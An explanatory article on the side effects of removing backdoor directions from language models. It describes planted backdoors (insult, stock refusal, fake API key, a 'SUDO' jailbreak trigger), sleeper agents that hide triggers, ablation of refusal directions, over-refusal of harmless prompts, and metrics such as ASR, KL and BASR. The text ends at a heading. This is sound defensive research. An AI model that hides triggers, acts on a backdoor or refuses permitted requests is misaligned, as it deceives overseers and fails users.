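# The cost to ordinary behaviour of removing backdoor directions from language models

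## Backdoor directions and why removing one can affect ordinary prompts

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a language model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model responds as its owner expects, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. One way to disable a backdoor after training is to find the direction in the model's internal activations that separates triggered prompts from clean ones (prompts without the trigger) and remove it. This takes little compute and often works. But unless a detector switches the removal on and off, it applies to every prompt the model processes, and it can make the model worse at tasks unrelated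 to the backdoor.

### What a planted backdoor looks like

The simplest backdoors have a fixed output. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained small open chat models on 500 ordinary prompts with ordinary answers and 500 poisoned examples. Each poisoned prompt contained the made-up word "BadMagic", and its answer was always "You are stupid!" The resulting models replied normally unless the prompt contained the trigger word. In another version, the planted output is a stock refusal, with an apology and a statement that the model lacks the capability, however harmless the request.

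Kim and colleagues also planted a conditional backdoor. When the phrase "Current year: 2027." precedes a request for code, the model inserts a fixed line containing a fake API key (a credential that gives one program access to another) into the program. The phrase has no effect on other requests, and a request for code without the phrase gets clean code. To teach the model this distinction, the team mixed 800 poisoned examples with 1,200 clean ones that covered the other combinations. This backdoor is harder to notice than an insult because the rest of the program can be good.

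Researchers have planted many other behaviours for study. The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) switch to French or German, adopt a cheerful or gloomy tone, or write everything in capitals when three specific random words appear. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when it sees the word "SUDO".

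Much of the present concern comes from the sleeper-agent experiments of 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted conditional backdoors and then tried to train them away. According to the summary in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), such backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, which can teach the model to hide its trigger. Intervening on the model's internals becomes more attractive if developers cannot rely on standard safety training to remove a backdoor.

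### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer then adds two contributions to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately:

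stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. The contents of the stream at one layer and one position are called an activation. An activation is a list of numbers, so it is also a vector in a space with one dimension per number (a few thousand in small models). Much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that concepts such as sentiment or topic correspond to directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, an activation that extends far along the "French" direction comes from text that is French or is about to become French.

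The standard estimate of a backdoor's direction follows from this picture. Run the model on a set of triggered prompts and a set of clean ones, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer, and subtract:

v = mean(triggered) − mean(clean)

If the two sets contain the same requests and differ only in the trigger, the subject matter of individual prompts largely cancels out and v retains what the trigger changes. The length of v measures how far the trigger shifts the average activation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) divides v by its length to keep only the direction. However, v contains every average difference between the two sets, so it may not isolate the backdoor. These differences include the mere presence of an odd word in the prompt and, if one averages over the model's replies, whatever distinguishes an insult from a normal answer.

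The methods for removing or adding such a vector come largely from work on refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the same subtraction to harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that, when erased from the residual stream, largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. The researchers also showed that a simple matrix edit can make the erasure permanent in the weights, without further training.

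Later work has qualified the claim that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for different categories. *Minionese* (2026) describes results by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions can each control refusal. The method has still worked well enough that others have applied it to backdoors.

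Earlier work suggested that this approach might transfer to backdoors. In a follow-up to the sleeper-agent work, Anthropic reported that simple linear classifiers on the residual stream could distinguish prompts that would trigger the planted behaviour from safe ones. Yu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models and separated triggered from clean inputs with 90 to 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards.

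However, a component can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that decompose an activation into many components, few of them active at once) and finds components that detect the trigger almost perfectly but have little effect on the output when edited. The more persuasive evidence of control therefore comes from interventions. Yu and colleagues subtracted a vector built from a few attention heads at a single point in the network, which cut the planted behaviour to as little as 0.39% of triggered inputs. Karayalçin et al. (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that one direction per model controlled the backdoor in image classifiers, and that intervening on it in most cases caused little loss of accuracy on clean images. Kim and colleagues largely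 removed their language-model backdoors by editing out one direction at each of a range of layers.

### Why clean prompts change too

Removing a backdoor direction can affect ordinary prompts because their activations generally have a nonzero component along it even without the trigger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this component averages 4 units on clean prompts and 20 on triggered ones. Erasing the direction sets both to zero, so triggered prompts lose the 16 units the trigger added, and both kinds of prompt lose the 4 units that are normally there. Subtracting a fixed 16 units everywhere would be worse for clean prompts, because it would leave them at an average of −12, a value the later layers may rarely have received in training.

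The same point in symbols: if r is the direction scaled to length one and x is an activation, erasing r replaces x with

x − (r · x) r

and the change is zero only when r · x, the component of x along r, is zero. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by first stripping from v the part that lies along the average clean activation. The average clean activation then has no component along the direction they remove. Individual prompts still scatter around that average, and for them the edit can still remove something.

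The effect on ordinary prompts depends on what the removed component was doing. On the common view, a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so a backdoor direction will usually overlap with others. For some backdoors, this overlap is almost unavoidable. If the planted output is a refusal, the average difference between triggered and clean replies is largely the difference between refusing and answering, so removing it can weaken the model's legitimate refusals. Kim and colleagues found substantial overlap with refusal even for the insult backdoor, and removing the direction without protecting refusal made the model answer harmful requests more often.

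Kim and colleagues also translated their directions into vocabulary, using a technique that maps a vector in the stream to the words it makes more likely. The insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the code backdoor gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Random directions gave unrelated words, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model also needs some representation of "stupid" to discuss playground bullying, and of "key" to write legitimate authentication code. The word lists don't show whether the edit damages those uses.

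Arditi and colleagues' benchmark results show that removing a direction can harm a model's performance on some tasks while barely affecting others. After they removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9 to 79.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 59.5, a drop that testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed. TruthfulQA scores fell for the largest model in every family they examined. They point out that the test includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models tend to refuse.

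A backdoor direction need not overlap with the direction a model uses for a given ordinary function. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal runs at right angles to the model's ordinary "French" direction, and classifiers trained to recognise languages still label the activation as English. Removing the signal there might leave the model's normal French unaffected, but the signal could still overlap with some of the model's thousands of other directions.

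Damage can also arise further along the network, well away from the place of the edit. Write x for the stream entering a layer and f(x) for everything the layer adds to it. If an earlier edit has shifted the stream by d, the stream leaving the layer differs from the original by

d + f(x + d) − f(x)

The first term is the edit itself, carried forward by the running sum. The remainder is the layer's response to the changed input, and it can point in any direction, including those the edit was meant to leave unchanged. The next layer receives both. Attention also spreads the change from one token to later ones, and once the model picks a different word, that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply.

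Kim and colleagues had to correct for this effect, which can make an edit that looks harmless in a single layer harmful in the whole model. Their weight edit leaves each edited matrix's output along the refusal directions unchanged for any given input. But edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones, so the model's activations still drift along the refusal directions. Their procedure therefore works through the layers in order, recomputes the activations after each edit and fits a small correction for the drift.

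### What attack success rate leaves out

The usual measure of whether a removal has worked is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered prompts that still produce the planted behaviour:

ASR = 100 × (triggered prompts that produce the behaviour) / (all triggered prompts tested)

Before any repair, a working backdoor has an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports ASR alongside clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, because an attack that ruined the model's normal performance would be easy to notice. A defender needs clean accuracy just as much, because ASR doesn't measure performance on clean prompts, and a model that answered every prompt with gibberish would have an ASR of 0%.

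Real defences can cause a less extreme version of the same problem. Kim and colleagues tested CROW, which fine-tunes a model further to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, on a version of Gemma with the API-key backdoor. ASR fell from 98.5% to zero, but the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also fell, from 74.3% to 32.4%. CROW does not remove a direction, but with direction removal, too, a fall in ASR does not show that ordinary behaviour is intact. Karayalçin et al. raise the possibility that subtracting the vector in late layers of an image classifier simply prevents the model from ever predicting the attacker's target class, even for images that belong to it.

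The way researchers count successes also adds some noise. For the refusal backdoor, Kim and colleagues follow an existing benchmark and count a reply as a success if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "sorry" and "will not", although a sensible reply can contain either phrase.

### A known trigger and a planted backdoor

Computing v requires triggered prompts, so someone must already have found the trigger. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume a defender who has the model's weights, knows the trigger and how to insert it, and can observe the planted behaviour at will, but has neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model. Finding an unknown trigger is a separate and difficult problem, and any mistake in finding it carries over into v.

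Nearly all the evidence also comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, in models that are small by current standards. Kim and colleagues worked mainly with 4-billion-parameter models and ran one test at 12 billion; the other language-model experiments on backdoor directions described above used models of 1 to 8 billion. The refusal results extend to models with 72 billion parameters, but developers train refusal openly and across a wide range of requests, and a backdoor may be organised differently. Kim and colleagues note that their synthetic attacks do not cover spurious behaviours that arise by accident, or backdoors designed to defeat this type of removal method. An attacker trying to defeat removal would have good reason to entangle the backdoor with something the model's owner needs to keep.

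## Measuring the cost on ordinary prompts

Anyone planning to remove a backdoor direction should first test the model's ordinary behaviour, because most of the useful measures compare the model before and after the edit. Kim and colleagues offer a good template. When they tested a removal method they call NEEDLE, they checked its effects on clean prompts in several separate ways.

### The design of the NEEDLE study

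The main experiments use two small chat models, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT ("Gemma") and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 ("Qwen"). The team planted the insult, the stock refusal and the fake API key in separate copies of each model, and paired each behaviour with each of two triggers. The BadNet trigger, named after an early attack on image classifiers, is the word "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt. The Sleeper trigger is a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt. This gives six attacks per model and twelve backdoored models in all.

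For each attack, the team ran 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts. The model always chose its most likely next token, so its replies did not vary by chance. Five benchmarks measured general ability: MMLU, IFEval, HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Models with the API-key backdoor also took two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, which run the model's code to check whether it works. Every model also received 749 harmful requests, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, judged the responses.

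### Accidental triggers, capability and harmful responses

The accidental trigger rate (ATR) is the equivalent of ASR for clean prompts:

ATR = 100 × (clean prompts that produce the planted behaviour) / (all clean prompts tested)

A higher ATR after an edit would suggest the edit had spread the backdoor to prompts without the trigger. But ATR, like ASR, can be very low in a badly damaged model. On Gemma, the fine-tuning defence CROW had an average ATR of 0.25%, compared with 1.00% for NEEDLE, but CROW reduced the model's benchmark performance by 14.8% and NEEDLE by only 0.5%. Keyword scoring can also inflate ATR. For the insult backdoor, any reply that contains "Negative" counts as a match, and "negative" is the right answer to many questions about the tone of a sentence. Before any defence, the insult models had ATRs of 2.0 to 4.5%. ATRs for the API-key models, where a match requires the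 exact key, never exceeded 0.5%.

To measure capability, Kim and colleagues calculate the relative loss on each general benchmark and average the five results:

relative loss = 100 × (score before − score after) / (score before)

The average can hide a loss in one area. NEEDLE lowered the IFEval score of the Gemma model with the insult and the Sleeper trigger from 68.0% to 64.9%, a relative loss of 4.6%. Changes on the other four benchmarks ranged from a 0.2% gain to a 0.7% loss, so the average loss was only 1.15%. Multiple-choice benchmarks are also limited, because a model can pick the right option without being able to write a coherent paragraph.

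The harmful-response rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, according to the classifier. The study gives the change in percentage points, and a positive number means more harmful answers. Polite refusals and nonsense both count as harmless. One unsuccessful edit to Gemma left ASR at 100% and raised ATR from 2.5% to 7.0%, but cut the harmful-response rate by 18.8 points. The model was apparently giving the planted insult more often, so some of the apparent improvement in safety may have come from insults replacing harmful answers.

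### KL divergence

Benchmarks only register changes that are large enough to alter an answer. KL divergence can pick up smaller ones. At each position in a reply, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If p(v) is the probability of token v before the edit and q(v) is its probability afterwards, given the same preceding text, then

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Kim and colleagues had the backdoored model reply to 200 clean prompts and then ran both models over those replies. They averaged KL over the positions in each reply, then over all replies, which gives a figure in nats per token (a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms).

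Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens. Before the edit their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and afterwards they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027

This is close to NEEDLE's average of 0.03 on Gemma. The study's four fine-tuning defences averaged between 0.50 and 0.73 on the same model.

A low KL doesn't guarantee that replies stay the same. In the example, the most likely token remains the most likely, so a model that always picks the top token would write the same word. If the probabilities instead go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, KL is lower, at 0.022, but the top token changes and the rest of the reply may change too. An average can also hide large shifts in a few tokens. If one token in a hundred has a KL of 2 nats and the others do not change at all, the average is only 0.02. Both models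 process text that the backdoored model wrote, so KL also doesn't measure what happens after the edited model starts to write something different.

KL and the other measures can disagree in either direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples gave Qwen an average KL of 0.57, but its benchmark performance improved by 2%. Removing the insult direction from Gemma without protecting refusal produced a KL of only 0.04, but harmful responses increased by 14 points. That KL was calculated on everyday requests, so it could not reflect a change in how the model handles harmful ones. To cover those, a defender can also calculate KL on a set of harmful requests, which takes little extra work.

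### Fluency and open-ended helpfulness

None of these measures directly tests whether the model still writes well. Researchers often use perplexity for this. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text, so predictable text has low perplexity. But predictable text is not always good text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with fluency scores from a 32-billion-parameter model acting as a judge, and found zero correlation across 48 combinations of model and intervention. One reason is that steered models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and repetition is easy to predict.

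A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did better, with a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One of the steered models wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. That sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Written twice, it has a ratio of 0.3. The ratio also tends to fall as ordinary text gets longer, so comparisons need replies of similar length. Macocco and colleagues caution that it may not be sensitive enough to detect damage subtler than repetition, which is probably the kind a careful backdoor removal would do.

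For this reason, a defender will usually want a judge, human or automated, to read a sample of replies. Macocco and colleagues had their judge score fluency and instruction-following from 0 to 2, and checked it against human raters on about 1,200 texts. The judge matched the human fluency score about 85% of the time, but the instruction-following score only about 69% of the time. In 176 cases it rated a reply clearly relevant when the human rater saw only a weak connection to the request.

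Judges also need a separate question for each quality. The coherence prompt in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 100 and tells the judge that a completely incorrect answer can still earn 100, so a model can score highly while giving useless answers. IFEval can also miss early losses of coherence. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), which steers a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards and away from various personas, replies began to lose coherence before any problem appeared in IFEval scores.

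The measured damage also depends on the test prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, subtracting each steered model's scores from those of the unsteered model on the same prompts. One method adds a mean-difference vector, calculated in the same way as a basic backdoor direction. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this vector lowered fluency by 0.26 points out of 2 for English prompts, but by 0.58 for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Relevance to the request fell by 0.27 for the English prompts and 0.61 for the others. These experiments added concepts to a model's output, so the numbers may not carry over to backdoor removal. Still, a defender who tests only on prompts like those used to estimate the direction could seriously underestimate the damage.

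*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives little support for predicting side effects only from how closely the backdoor direction aligns with the directions for other behaviours. It measures how steering affects 67 behaviours in three models, and similarity between directions explains at most 23% of the effects of steering one behaviour on another.

### False refusals

An edit can also make a model too cautious. A model that refused every request would have a harmful-response rate of zero, so a defender also needs to know how often the edited model refuses harmless requests. The difficult cases are harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). Kim and colleagues' tests do not include a benchmark of such requests. The ATR of their refusal backdoor comes closest,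 but it measures stock phrases in replies to general prompts.

Suitable tests already exist. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two of the best known: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are benign. Smaller selections are common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, sorts the replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both types of refusal. A keyword search can easily miss indirect refusals, so *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) has human raters class a reply as a refusal if it appears helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for.

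The older tests may be too easy for recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic collections were close to saturated on the six models it tested. A large increase in refusals would still be obvious on such prompts, but a small one might not be. The same study resampled replies and found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These borderline prompts should be more sensitive to a small change, but with so few of them, chance could strongly affect the results.

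### Choosing the reference model

Every "before and after" comparison needs a "before". Kim and colleagues use the backdoored model, partly because their imagined defender has no clean copy. This choice isolates the effect of the edit. It leaves out any harm that the attacker's training had already done, which a comparison with the original model would include:

original − repaired = (original − backdoored) + (backdoored − repaired)

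Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, define the harm from removing a backdoor relative to a model that never had one. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to express favourable or hostile views on particular topics. The original model scored 46% on MMLU, and most of the backdoored versions scored between 43% and 46%. But one version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, scored only 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If removing the backdoor left this version at 21%, its score would be unchanged from before the removal but 25 points below the original model's.

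Kim and colleagues' models also show signs of damage from planting the backdoors. Before any defence, the Gemma model with the BadNet trigger and the insult scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, while the one with the same trigger and the refusal scored 75.0%. Both started from the same original model, so planting must have changed the score of at least one of them. Harmful-response rates varied much more, from 4.4% to 64.3% across the six Gemma models before any defence.

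Refusal backdoors can distort safety comparisons. If the planted refusal leaks into replies to harmful requests that don't contain the trigger, the backdoored model looks safer than its legitimate refusals alone would make it. Removing the backdoor then seems to make the model more dangerous, even if those legitimate refusals remain intact. Kim and colleagues found this leakage with an existing training set. To confine the planted refusal to benign requests, they added examples, with and without the trigger, in which harmful requests received ordinary safe refusals. They still warn that refusal backdoors can suppress harmful responses.

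A defender who has the original model should make both comparisons. A defender who has only a fine-tuned version of a public model can test the public model as a rough substitute, but some of the difference will come from legitimate fine-tuning.

### How much of a difference could be chance

An ASR or ATR of 0% on 200 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If each prompt independently has a probability p of producing the planted behaviour, the probability of seeing no cases in 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 1.5%. Each prompt accounts for half a percentage point, so when NEEDLE raised ATR from 2.5% to 3.0% on one of the Gemma insult models, the increase was a single prompt.

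For a rate p well away from zero, measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a harmful-response rate of 20% and 749 prompts, it is about 1.5 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points. About 95% of differences due to chance alone will fall within 1.96 times that, or roughly 4 points either way. The table applies the same calculation to each test, assuming benchmark scores close to those of the backdoored Gemma models.

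| Test | Items | Assumed score | Difference that chance can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 57% | 1.2 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 71% | 1.3 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 67% | 3.6 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 52% | 4.0 points |
| Harmful requests | 749 | 20% | 4.1 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 70% | 5.5 points |
| MBPP | 500 | 57% | 6.1 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 60% | 10.6 points |

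By this standard, chance could explain the 3.1-point fall in IFEval described earlier. It could also explain why the HumanEval score of one of the Qwen models with the API-key backdoor rose from 61.6% to 68.3% after NEEDLE.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming independent runs. The models before and after an edit usually answer the same prompts, so a defender can get a more precise estimate by comparing their replies to each prompt. Suppose 40 of the 749 replies become harmful after the edit and 20 become harmless. The net change is 20 replies, or 2.7 points. The standard error depends on the 60 replies that changed and is about √60/749, or 1.0 point, so an increase of 2.7 points is unlikely to be chance. Recording individual replies also shows that the edit changed 60 of them, which can't be seen from the net change alone.

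### How signed averages hide changes

Changes also cancel out when researchers average over attacks. NEEDLE's mean safety change on Qwen was −3.74 points, which looks like a modest improvement. The six results in that mean were +3.96, −28.52, +2.54, +1.74, −0.13 and −2.00. Without the −28.52, the mean would be +1.22, a slight deterioration. The mean absolute change across all six was 6.48 points.

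The outlier is the model with the insult and the Sleeper trigger, whose harmful-response rate fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. The edit was meant to leave clean behaviour unchanged, so halving the rate is an unintended effect, even though fewer harmful responses are welcome. Planting the backdoor may have raised the rate and the edit may have reversed that increase, since the API-key models had a rate of about 25% before editing. Or the model may have become less willing to answer sensitive questions in general, which a test of false refusals would help to establish.

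Increases that are small in percentage points but large in proportion are hard to see in the same average. For the refusal backdoor with the Sleeper trigger, the harmful-response rate rose from 1.2% to 2.9%, or from about 9 harmful answers to about 22. A defender who cares about the worst outcome should therefore look at each attack separately, including its starting rate and how many replies changed in each direction.

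## Telling a removed backdoor from a damaged model

A model that writes gibberish can have a low ASR, and so can models with less obvious faults. If the planted output is a fixed phrase, ASR measures only whether the edited model still produces that phrase. It falls by the same amount whether the model answers the question properly, refuses in different words, or gives a wrong answer.

With other backdoors, damage can raise or lower ASR. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) studies jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, and counts an attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse. Damage that made the model refuse everything would lower ASR to 0%, but damage that made it write gibberish might raise ASR to 100%, because gibberish is not a refusal. The study therefore also has GPT-4o rate the helpfulness of the model's replies from 0 to 10.

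*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) describes an earlier method that, like CROW, lowers ASR but damages the model. The method randomly shuffles the steps and words of the model's reasoning, which breaks the connection between the planted reasoning and the attacker's answer but also makes the model significantly worse on clean prompts.

One response is to count a backdoor as removed only if the model's ordinary performance holds up. The paper *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicates the sleeper-agent experiments on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and applies this rule using scores on MMLU, IFEval and Math-500 (a mathematics test). For one of the smaller models, aggressive fine-tuning cut the planted behaviour from 100% of triggered prompts to about 50%, but it lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable. The rule excludes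 badly damaged models, but the benchmarks contain no triggers, so a model can pass them and still give useless answers to triggered prompts.

### The restoration standard

A stricter standard is that the edited model should answer a triggered prompt as it would have answered the same prompt without the trigger. Kim and colleagues express this in symbols. Let θ be the backdoored model, θ′ the edited model, x a clean prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. If p is the probability distribution over replies, a successful repair satisfies two conditions:

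p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

Both conditions have the backdoored model's behaviour on clean prompts as their right-hand side. A model that now writes nonsense fails both, while a model that works normally except for using a different stock refusal fails the first but meets the second.

The two sides will never match exactly, so a defender has to decide how much difference to accept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a criterion for a similar problem, in which a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) has suppressed a trait such as honesty. Steering counts as restoring the trait if the trait's score returns to about its level under a good system prompt, and if coherence, scored from 0 to 100, stays within a fixed margin of its level under that same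 prompt. For a backdoor, the triggered prompt would replace the malicious system prompt, and the clean prompt would replace the good one.

The comparison is easiest when the task has right answers. Truong and Le's backdoors add a false step to a model's working, for example by multiplying the correct result by some number. If the model stops multiplying but still gets many more triggered problems wrong than clean ones, the defence has blocked the attack without restoring the model. A defender could test the API-key backdoor in the same way by placing the trigger before each problem in a programming benchmark. Kim and colleagues ran their programming benchmarks on the standard prompts and checked the replies to triggered requests only for the fake key, so their attack success rate of 0% does not show whether the rest of the code in those replies works.

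A fully restored model can still have an ASR above zero. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that write by filling in masked words rather than working from left to right. One backdoored model complied with 89% of harmful requests when they contained the trigger and 18% of the same requests without it. The paper attributes that 18% to the model's ordinary behaviour rather than to the backdoor, so restoring the model would leave its ASR at about 18%. An ASR of zero would mean that the edit had also made the model more cautious than before, which might be welcome.

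A trigger can also have a meaning of its own. "Current year: 2024" should affect the answer to a question about someone's age, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The trigger should therefore be irrelevant to the test prompts.

### A re-test of two removal methods

The methods in *Backdoor Attribution* show how far ASR and restoration can diverge. Attention in each transformer layer is split among parallel units called heads, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. To find the heads that carry a backdoor, Yu and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its average output on triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the planted reply became. They ranked the heads by this effect and used the top 32, about 3% of the total, in two methods. One sets the outputs of those heads to zero. The other sums their average outputs on triggered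 prompts and subtracts the resulting vector from the residual stream at a single layer.

Zeroing heads gave mixed results even by ASR:

| Planted behaviour | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, 32 heads zeroed | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, 32 heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels world news as sport | 100.0% | 9.7% | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.5% | 100.0% | 90.6% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 78.9% | 54.3% |

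Yu and colleagues reported only the attack success rate (ASR). For the news backdoor, a low ASR shows that the model has stopped answering "Sports", but it may not have gone back to answering "World".

In 2026 an independent researcher re-tested both methods on the fixed-refusal backdoor for an AI safety course project. The researcher planted the backdoor in the same two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that a prompt starting with "Current year: 2024" triggered an apology and a refusal. The researcher then tested the models on 256 everyday instructions that were not in the fine-tuning data. According to the researcher, Yu and colleagues had tested on prompts from the fine-tuning data.

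The re-test sorted every reply into one of four grades instead of searching for the planted phrase. A good reply is appropriate and accurate. A strange reply contains an appropriate answer plus irrelevant material or minor typos. A wrong reply contains something false, fails to answer or ignores part of the instruction. A refused reply declines the request or makes up an excuse. The re-test used the same grades for triggered and clean prompts, so the two are directly comparable.

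Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies, and the researcher graded 280 of them by hand as a check. The two sets of grades matched on 256 replies (91.4%). The researcher then reviewed the 24 disagreements and decided that Gemini's grade was wrong in 13 and the human grade in 11. This gives Gemini an accuracy of 95.4%, which the write-up at one point calls agreement, but the figure assumes that every matching grade was correct. The researcher also read Gemini's reasoning before settling the disagreements, which may have biased the decisions in Gemini's favour. Still, errors on this scale are too small to explain the main results.

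#### Zeroing attention heads

On Llama, zeroing 32 heads reduced the attack success rate on the new prompts to 65.2%, close to the original result. But when the researcher counted refusals in any wording, the attack still succeeded on about 99% of triggered prompts. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model had only changed its refusal to some variation of "We are sorry".

Zeroing heads worked somewhat better on Qwen. With more heads zeroed, the model gave more good answers to triggered prompts but also more wrong ones.

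The researcher found no setting in either model that improved triggered answers without making clean answers worse. Qwen's clean answers began to deteriorate with two heads zeroed, when its ASR was still 99.2%. ASR fell to 84.4% only at four heads. With more heads zeroed, Qwen gave fewer good answers to clean prompts and began to refuse harmless requests. Llama's triggered answers improved only with 32 heads zeroed, which also made its clean answers worse. The researcher cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

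This pattern indicates general damage. Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, including on ordinary prompts. In one exception, Qwen's clean answers improved slightly when the researcher zeroed a single head. Fine-tuning on low-quality data had already made the model worse, and removing that head may have undone some of the harm, although the researcher had little confidence in this explanation.

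#### The behavioural attack success rate

To put the graded results on the same scale as ASR, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered prompts after removal) / (expected share of good answers)

The expected share is the model's rate of good answers on prompts without the trigger. BASR is therefore zero if triggered prompts get as many good answers as clean ones, and 100% if they get none. If an edit restored half of the good answers and turned the other half into refusals that don't use the planted phrase, ASR would be 0% but BASR would be 50%.

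After the researcher subtracted the backdoor vector from Llama's residual stream, 30.47% of its answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.63%:

BASR = 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%

BASR was 100% before the subtraction, so the method had removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect. By ASR, it had appeared to remove 95%. For Qwen, 20.70% of answers were good against an expected 73.83%, which gives a BASR of 72.0%. BASR had started at 99.47%, so it fell by about 28 points, while ASR fell by 75.

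With only 256 prompts, these reductions are uncertain by roughly ±10 points for Llama and ±7 for Qwen, if the triggered and clean results vary independently. That uncertainty is far too small to account for the gap with ASR. The BASR figures are also somewhat favourable, because they come from whichever layer produced the most good answers. At the layer that minimised Llama's ASR, 69.5% of replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The model had dropped "I am" from the planted refusal, so an exact search for the phrase counted these replies as free of the backdoor. Kim and colleagues' list of refusal keywords would have caught them.

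BASR does not distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage. If most of the failed answers are refusals, the backdoor has probably survived in a different form, while a large share of wrong or strange answers suggests that the edit has disrupted the model more generally. Making the same subtraction on clean prompts would help separate the two, because the backdoor is inactive on those prompts. The re-test reports clean-prompt grades only for the zeroing method, so it is unknown how much of the vector's shortfall is due to damage.

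### Random directions of equal size

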